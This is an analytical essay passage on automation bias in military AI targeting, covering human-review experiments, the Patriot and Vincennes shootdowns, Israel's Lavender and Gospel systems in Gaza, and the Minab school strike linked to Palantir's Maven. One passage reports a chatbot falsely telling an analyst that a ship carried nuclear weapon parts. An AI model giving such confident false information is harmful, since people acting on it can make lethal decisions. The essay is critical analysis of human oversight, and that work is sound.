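More time also helps people judge an AI's advice for themselves. Cao and colleagues limited how long people could study a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion, and how long they had to decide afterwards. Less time to decide made people stick closer to the AI's answer, while a longer first look made them trust their own judgment more. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the AI better on problems that required spatial reasoning, even when rushed. The experiment had only 40 participants, but Rastogi and colleagues also found that extra time reduced people's anchoring on the AI's answer.

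Knowledge of the subject gives the most consistent protection, according to Romeo and Conti, though the radiologists show its limits. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, telling people about an AI's possible errors also made them check more. They checked less when the screen combined everything into a single matching score, although their decisions were no worse. Many targeting tools produce a similar number, the confidence score.

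Explanations often do little to help people catch a machine's mistakes. In one experiment, coloured maps that showed radiologists where the AI had detected a problem improved accuracy when the AI was right, but encouraged false diagnoses when it was wrong. People often treat an explanation as a further reason to believe the answer. However, in an experiment with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI in hard tasks if they made its answers easier to check. So an officer would probably gain more from a link to the original drone video than from a paragraph on why the software classified the building as a depot.

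Holding people responsible may do little to improve how well they check a machine's advice. RSNA lists a sense of accountability among the possible safeguards for radiologists, but stressing responsibility had no significant effect in the hiring experiment, and Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with.

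Most of the measures that work take time or effort, but armies buy targeting software largely to save both. An officer who first has to assess each building independently will approve fewer strikes in an hour.

### Two shootdowns

Experiments can't reproduce the fear and confusion of combat, but investigators have studied cases in which crews had to judge a machine's output in battle. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The usual practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

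The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that a Patriot crew had fired on a Tornado jet after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had queried the aircraft electronically and received no reply, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

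The crew had the authority to hold fire, so the decision was formally a human one. But they had no other source of information and weren't in the habit of doubting the one they had. With a minute to decide, they could do little except choose whether to believe the screen.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

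Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected correct output from the combat system, but the label fits only loosely. The Navy's account suggests that the crew misread correct data because they expected an attack, which is different from considering the machine's answer and distrusting it. Better software might not have helped a crew already misreading its displays.

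Trusting the machine more might have saved the airliner, but trusting it less might have saved the Tornado, so a general instruction to do either would reduce one kind of accident and make the other more likely. The crews that fired also believed they were under attack, so waiting seemed dangerous. An officer approving a strike on a building that has stood for years can usually wait, unless the software or the commander sets too fast a pace.

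### A reviewer with seconds

The evidence suggests that a reviewer who has only seconds for each target, as some Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly did, will approve most of what the software proposes, including most of its less obvious errors. The reviewer may well catch a mistake that is plain on the screen, such as a bus labeled as a tank. But a mistake that shows up only in another source, such as failing to account for a family that moved into the building last week, will almost certainly get through, because even a skilled reviewer can't catch it without that information.

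The person and the machine together may then be about as accurate as the machine alone. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and the students who used it got about 89 right, even though they had correct instruments in front of them.

The cadets' 8% is probably close to a best case. They formed their own view before they saw the advice, the picture contained everything they needed, and the advice was wrong often enough to keep them alert. A targeting officer usually sees the software's conclusion first, may not have the underlying evidence, and works with a tool that is presumably right most of the time. The officer also has more experience than a cadet and knows that people may die, but it is uncertain whether this makes up for those disadvantages. Romeo and Conti conclude from limited evidence that risk has no significant effect on automation bias,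 but the experiments did not involve decisions about whom to kill.

The results of these experiments also vary too widely to provide a catch rate for the earlier formula for errors that survive review. Reviewers might catch anywhere from a small minority to a large majority of wrong nominations, depending on the task and the people.

No published experiment seems to have tested serving targeting officers on realistic target nominations, at the pace of a real campaign, with a known number of wrong ones mixed in. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its subjects were not yet officers. The researchers suggest testing sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

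How well people catch rare errors is also largely untested in this setting. The AI advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task and in 30% of the radiologists' main set of scans. An officer who sees one bad nomination in a hundred over a 12-hour shift might do much worse, but a 12-minute survey can't show that. No one has published a test of how often targeting staff notice that software has left something off a list.

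*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. People might believe fluent, confident prose more readily than a coloured box or a score, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Armies already use language models to summarise the evidence for a target, but nobody has published data on how often officers notice that a summary is wrong.

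## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The war in Gaza is the best-documented case of officers approving targets that software had suggested. Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Over the next five weeks, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) struck 15,000 targets in Gaza, compared with about 6,000 during the 51-day war of 2014. Three programs reportedly helped find targets. The Gospel suggests buildings, Lavender rates people as possible targets, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a targeted person comes home. People still approved the strikes, so the main definitions of autonomous weapons don't cover these programs.

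*Stop Saying "AI"* notes that what outsiders know about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Nearly all the analysts are anonymous, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

### How the Gospel finds buildings

The Washington Post described the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) in a December 2024 investigation. The program draws on "the pool", a store of intercepted messages, satellite and drone images, and social media data. Hundreds of algorithms make predictions from this data, and the Gospel combines them to produce a set of coordinates. One algorithm searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. An analyst vets each suggested target. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the army's list of places and people to attack.

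No public source gives a score or threshold for the Gospel. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably learns the same way as Lavender, but notes that much less is known about it.

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts had at times produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence described the work to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, for the November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’*. One said that a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it. Another said that staff worked from a checklist and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

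### How Lavender scores people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the same two outlets, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses.

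Lavender probably uses "positive-unlabelled learning". Staff give the algorithm data on people they believe to be militants, along with data on many people whose status they don't know. The algorithm identifies what people in the first group have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble that group. No one in the data is labelled as a civilian. Human Rights Watch found this method described in a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, and believes the tool presented was either Lavender or one built on the same technology.

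Officers then choose a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. According to four of Abraham's sources, Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this was the peak and that the number kept changing with the threshold. On days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began suggesting police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

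Some of these mistakes began with the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If people label a rescue worker as a militant in the training data, the software may flag other rescue workers as a result.

### What the 10% error rate measured

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. It isn't publicly known how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

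The sample of 300 people was probably big enough, since chance would usually move the result by no more than three or four percentage points. A bigger problem is that "affiliated with Hamas" could include people outside its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A ministry clerk is not a lawful target just because of that job.

The rate also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. In an invented example, 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 10% of them are wrongly marked. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, 30% of them wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list nearly doubles, to 19%, but the officers may still believe it is 10%. Abraham does not report whether anyone repeated the check at lower thresholds.

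### Twenty seconds

According to the officers, the only check they had to make on a suspected junior militant was that the person was male, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice, and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

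This check could catch only a few kinds of mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors happened when a militant gave his phone to someone else, such as a son or an older brother. If the militant's wife had the phone, the officer would hear a woman and stop, but if his brother had it, the officer would hear a man and approve the strike. Listening for ten minutes would not have caught that error unless the officer also checked who the man was.

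Two of the officers defended relying on the software. One said it made sense to spend an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior fighter. The other, B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point that grief can impair judgment, and people who choose targets by hand also make mistakes, but officers reviewing the software's recommendations could check more than the target's sex.

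The officers' accounts conflict on dates. The blanket approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another source said the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army may have relied on Lavender with almost no review for only a few days.

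### Waiting for the target to come home

Officers use "Where's Daddy?" to decide where to attack. It tracks people from the target lists by their phones and alerts an officer when one of them reaches a particular place, often the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing, subject to a check on how many civilians the strike might kill. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm any other technical details. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

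A phone's location is weak evidence of where its owner is. Abraham reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was out, because officers had not checked in real time that he was home. *‘A mass assassination factory’* describes a strike on 10 October 2023 that hit an apartment building and killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. It isn't publicly known whether tracking software was used in that strike.

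Estimates of the number of nearby civilians also relied on phones. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula. Analysts estimated how many people were still in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the screen showed green and a commander could decide whether to bomb.

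So a building that normally housed 40 people could show green with ten people inside. If half the phones in the district had dead batteries, it could show green with 20 inside. Just Security adds that people in a war zone often crowd together, so one house may be full even if most of the district's residents have left. People had chosen a poor formula, even if the software did the division correctly.

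### The army's reply

The IDF rejects most of this account. In its April 2024 reply to the *Guardian*'s questions about Lavender, it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions.

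A longer statement, IDF (2024), which the army updated on 19 October 2026, says that an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Analysts may not rely solely on a suggestion from the Gospel or on a person's presence in Lavender. The IDF says that both tools help analysts find relevant information, make fewer mistakes and work more precisely.

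The IDF also says it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that its rules forbid approving strikes by category. It denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says most of its munitions are precision-guided and that the unguided bombs it uses are standard in developed militaries. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians, and Abraham's sources partly agreed.

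The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be telling the truth if the rules existed but units ignored them or obtained exceptions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, and says the open question is whether anyone properly analyses a target after the software's initial screening. A list of candidates who still need checking would not be a list of approved targets, but the difference hardly matters if officers then check only the candidates' sex.

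It is harder to accept the IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist. In his 2023 presentation, the officer who headed AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people make the final decisions, which fits the IDF's account. Three people familiar with the systems separately told the Post that Lavender gives each person a score.

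### Three minutes, five hours or no check at all

The Post's investigation is the most useful test of Abraham's account because its reporters did their own interviews, with more than a dozen people. Some of its anonymous sources, however, may be the same people +972 interviewed. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s report on Lavender was not independent confirmation.

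The Post found that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. It also found that the army had weakened its rules for confirming Lavender's predictions. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Later, poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and at times they only had to confirm that the target was male.

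Senior commanders were not in a good position to make up for this. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to examine Lavender's suggestions more closely would therefore not have known which findings they were.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their only source for this is the Post's investigation, which partly supports them. A range of three minutes to five hours contradicts the idea that every review took seconds. But soldiers who only had to confirm that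 a target was male could have done so in seconds, and some confirmed nothing. Review times most likely varied widely between units, targets and weeks of the war.

The staffing figures suggest that the army could have vetted everyone on the list briefly, or a much shorter list thoroughly, but could not have vetted everyone thoroughly in the first weeks of the war. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory". If each had spent eight hours a day on nothing but vetting, they would have had 2,400 hours a day in total. Spending three minutes on each of 37,000 people would have taken 1,850 hours, or less than a day, while spending five hours on each would have taken 185,000 hours, or about 11 weeks.

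Kahn and colleagues' account of what commanders accepted is better supported. Abraham's own sources said that the army knew Lavender made mistakes and accepted a certain rate of them. Hurried review therefore can't always be separated from permissive rules. If a commander decides that confirming a target's sex is enough, an officer who does this in 20 seconds has done everything required. Giving that officer an hour would change little unless the rules also required checking the intelligence.

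### Who set the number of civilians

According to two of Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers in the first weeks to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It had not previously authorised any civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. For some senior commanders, it reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. The Post cites testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, that also gives a figure of about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level Hamas member. Peter Gersten, an American general, said that in the campaign against the Islamic State he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

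These limits are hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it assesses each strike individually. Both could be true if a limit only determines which strikes an officer may approve without asking a superior, and the officer still has to assess each one. But Abraham's sources said officers made no such assessment for strikes on junior militants.

Better software or slower review would not remove the harm that such a limit permits. One officer, whom Abraham calls A., gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 men, 10% of whom are not militants, and a strike on each man's home kills him and the ten civilians inside.

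| What changes | Houses struck | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers approve every strike | 1,000 | 900 | 10,100 |
| Reviewers catch half of the wrongly marked men | 950 | 900 | 9,550 |
| Reviewers catch all of them | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Commanders allow at most five civilian deaths per strike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even perfect review would prevent only about 11% of the civilian deaths in this example. The other 89% of those killed are the families and neighbours of men the software identified correctly. A limit of five would stop every strike, though the army would then have to find the men somewhere else, use a smaller weapon or let them go. B. said that when the limit fell to five after the first week, officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The army later raised the limit.

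The example leaves out empty houses and strikes that missed. If 40% of the men were wrongly marked instead of 10%, misidentification would account for about 42% of the civilian deaths. So the software's accuracy matters more as officers lower the threshold.

Some of the bombing had little to do with identifying anyone. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were "power targets", a term +972's sources use for high-rises and public buildings that the army attacks largely to put pressure on Palestinian society. One source described looking for high-rises with half a floor that could be linked to Hamas. Even if an analyst spent all day confirming that the link was real, the army would still bring down the whole building.

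Software made permissive rules far more destructive. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. Without Lavender, permission to bomb their homes would have applied to far fewer houses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary, concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

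### What has come out since 2025

The 2025 reports on recorded Palestinian phone calls showed how much data Israeli intelligence collected, but not how officers reviewed targets. Microsoft withdrew some services after the reports.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the paper, they describe everyone above the threshold as a target for attack. The IDF disputes this. Rehak's description of Lavender's data relies partly on earlier journalism, including Abraham's, so it does not independently confirm how officers used the scores.

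The most prominent new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026. It features 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services (Tech Times UK, *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza*, 2026). The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors, Abraham and Szor, say in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that the film shows the killing of civilians was "a calculated and intentional act". If they are right, machine error explains little of the harm, because commanders expected the deaths when they approved the strikes.

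The film adds a lot of testimony but less independent evidence than readers might infer from the number 24, because its co-director, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the Lavender investigation and the film draws partly on earlier reporting. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* includes an interview that presents AI as a way to assess and reduce collateral damage. In a statement it updated a month after the premiere, the IDF rejects as "completely false" claims that its tools choose targets autonomously or are used in unlawful strikes.

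Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that political demand for bombing came first and that AI supplied the targets. He cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said he didn't care about targets. The account fits B.'s memory of superiors shouting for more, but it doesn't show how much less the army would have bombed without AI, since a government that didn't care about targets might have bombed anyway.

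### Records that could settle it

Ben Daniel cites Gaza's Health Ministry, which had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. The UN found that 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month, belonged to 1,340 families. Neither figure distinguishes deaths caused by machine error from those caused by hurried review or permissive rules. A family might have died because Lavender marked the wrong man, because an officer missed a sign that the target had moved out, or because a commander had approved killing the family along with the target.

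To measure Lavender's errors, investigators would need to establish who the marked people were from evidence that Lavender had not used, and compare the findings with each person's score at the time and the threshold in force that day. If the errors were concentrated among people with low scores, much of the blame would belong to whoever lowered the threshold.

The software's logs would show hurried review if they record when an officer opened and approved a nomination and which evidence the officer looked at. Investigators could then compare quick and slow reviews of people with similar scores. If officers who took an hour rejected a much larger share of the wrongly marked people than those who took a minute, haste caused some of the harm. If both groups approved nearly all of them, the officers probably lacked the information to recognize the errors or the authority to reject the nominations.

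The best evidence on permissive rules is probably in the target files. Five of +972's sources said that the file for a private home records how many civilians an attack may kill. If the number of deaths usually matched the number in the file, commanders had accepted those deaths in advance. If far more people died, the estimates were too low. The changes B. described in the limit on civilian deaths would also be useful evidence. If civilian deaths per strike fell when the limit dropped to five and rose again when it went up, while the software and the checks stayed the same, the limit was responsible for much of the difference.

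## The US campaign in Iran and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the US military called Operation Epic Fury. Within hours, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The accounts of the Minab strike concern how one target got onto the strike list, and most come from anonymous officials. Public accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza, by contrast, come largely from officers who approved many target nominations.

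### AI in the first days of the war

Central Command, which ran the American side of the campaign, confirmed within a week that it was using AI tools to manage large amounts of data quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 5 March US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, about 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

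A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, about three times the average rate over the first 38 days. But reviewers did not have to judge each target just before launch. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. There was time to check the older targets properly, though the facts about them could also have changed since they were first listed.

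The main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. He said it merged intelligence, matched targets to units, and generated plans of attack, including which munitions to use. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

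The role of Anthropic's model Claude is less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and does not directly create targets. Both reports could be true if Maven produced the candidates and Claude ranked them or summarised the evidence. The figure of 1,000 is also the number of targets US forces struck that day, so someone may have confused the two. No public account appears to connect Claude to the school strike. The day before the war began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the military was apparently still using it.

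Cooper insisted that humans gave the approval, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not know enough about the Pentagon's use of AI to tell whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. There is no public evidence that any strike went ahead without approval, but the Pentagon does not seem to have explained what approving a target on the first day involved.

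### Two missiles

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during morning classes. Parents were hurrying there to take their children home, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

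Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although early coverage described the building as a girls' school.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and Iran has no Tomahawks. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

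Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," which comes close to an admission. In a later interview he said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

### A record nine years out of date

In March, people familiar with the strike disagreed about what the planners had meant to hit. One told the Washington Post that the building was an approved target that had been identified as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether US forces had hit the school by accident or mistaken it for the depot. More accurate missiles or better-checked coordinates can prevent an accidental hit, but not a strike on a school that planners believe is a depot.

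Later accounts suggest the school was misidentified. According to Crust News, the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that Central Command had fired at coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

That label had once been right. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The work appears to have been finished by 2017, so the label had been wrong for about nine years by the time of the strike. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance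 on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, an account of a Bloomberg investigation. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

One analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, so the information never reached the people who planned the strike.

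Anyone can check the satellite images, but only unnamed officials have described what was in the database and what the analyst logged. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed either.

### Whether AI was to blame

In March, officials told the New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime, although investigators had looked at AI's role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same conclusion from its own unnamed sources. But in September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven.

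These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of the officials claimed that Maven was the source of the military label. According to Torpey, the site was already catalogued as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an omission error.

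AI can also supply the false information itself. In another case Torpey mentions, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly claimed a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. A more truthful model might have prevented that mistake, but in Minab, an accurate summary of the target record would still have described the school as a military site.

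Better image recognition might not have helped either, because a program could correctly identify the school as a two-storey building without showing who used it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure recognition of objects such as vehicles.

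Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. But after the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies. So software could apparently have done part of the checking that some users assumed Maven was doing. There are no public figures on how many stale records the new features find or miss.

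### Haste and missing reviewers

Bloomberg's sources also blamed the pace of the war. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and hitting more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for extra confirmation. Work on target lists had once taken hours and now took minutes.

CNN reported in July that analysts had not been able to update all the records before the war. Two of its sources said that senior commanders ignored warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The warnings seem to have been about outdated information in general. No source appears to have said that anyone told a commander this particular building was a school, which would be much worse.

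The military had also cut the staff whose job was to look for such mistakes. ProPublica reports that in 2025 Trump officials sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths that the Pentagon had been close to putting into practice. According to Torpey, teams working on civilian harm across the department had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

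Haste can't explain why the record was wrong, because analysts had about nine years to correct it, nearly all of them before the war. The outdated data is also the best-supported part of the account, since public images back it up and officials have described it in much the same way since March. The evidence that haste and overreliance on Maven kept the error from being caught is weaker because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, though some of them were involved in the review and so were well placed to know.

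Target lists included the wrong buildings long before Maven, and staff working by hand might have approved this one too. But they would probably have had less reason to assume that something else had already checked the record.

### What investigators have found

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to WFMD. An official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

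The military never ordered the detailed intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike. The official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, with no ties to agencies that might have been involved. Avoiding such ties is a good reason not to leave the matter to the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database reportedly contained the error. But Central Command, which carried out the strike, chose the investigator and received the findings, so the investigation was not fully independent.

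In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of early December, the report does not appear to be public.

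The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. According to Torpey, the mission concluded that US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and considered the failure to correct the outdated record worse than simple negligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

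The finding of recklessness depends on what the people who ordered the strike knew. If commanders ignored warnings that many records were out of date, as CNN's sources said, that would support the finding. It would be harder to sustain against an officer who approved the target from the database entry alone, without hearing of those warnings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a simpler argument in March, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument doesn't require proving what any particular officer knew.

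### The hearing of 16 September

Two days before Bloomberg published its investigation, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio reports that they worried targeting may now move faster than people can verify it.

The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the witnesses publicly. In a March letter, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth what role AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and "making legal determinations", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The department has not publicly answered the letter either, citing the investigation. At a Senate hearing in the spring, Hegseth defended the use of AI in general and said it gives the military an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles", Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead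 on AI*.

Supporters of AI targeting often say that what matters is who makes the final decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. This is a sensible way to separate targeting software from autonomous weapons, but it doesn't address the witnesses' complaint about the quality of the approval, because Maven was only supporting the kill chain when it recommended the Minab site.

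### Why the rules on autonomy did not apply

If the public accounts are right, no company rule or directive definition in force at the time would have treated the Minab strike as autonomous. Software recommended the target, people approved it, and the missiles flew to preset coordinates. Under Directive 3000.09, that makes the Tomahawk semi-autonomous at most. According to Just Security, AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone aimed and fired a weapon, which calls into question definitions that focus on the weapon.

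The restriction on autonomous warfare in Anthropic's Pentagon terms would not have stopped Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve. The weapons clause in the contract OpenAI signed the day before the strike would not have applied either, even if the military had been using OpenAI's models.

The other first-day strikes would be classified the same way if a person approved each target. A strike that software ordered by itself would be classified differently, but nobody has reported one.

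Stricter classification might have helped a little. If Maven had needed the senior review that autonomous weapons go through, realistic tests might have shown that it didn't flag stale records, and operators might have learned this in training. But the review would not have corrected the entry for Minab.

### What a reviewer would have needed

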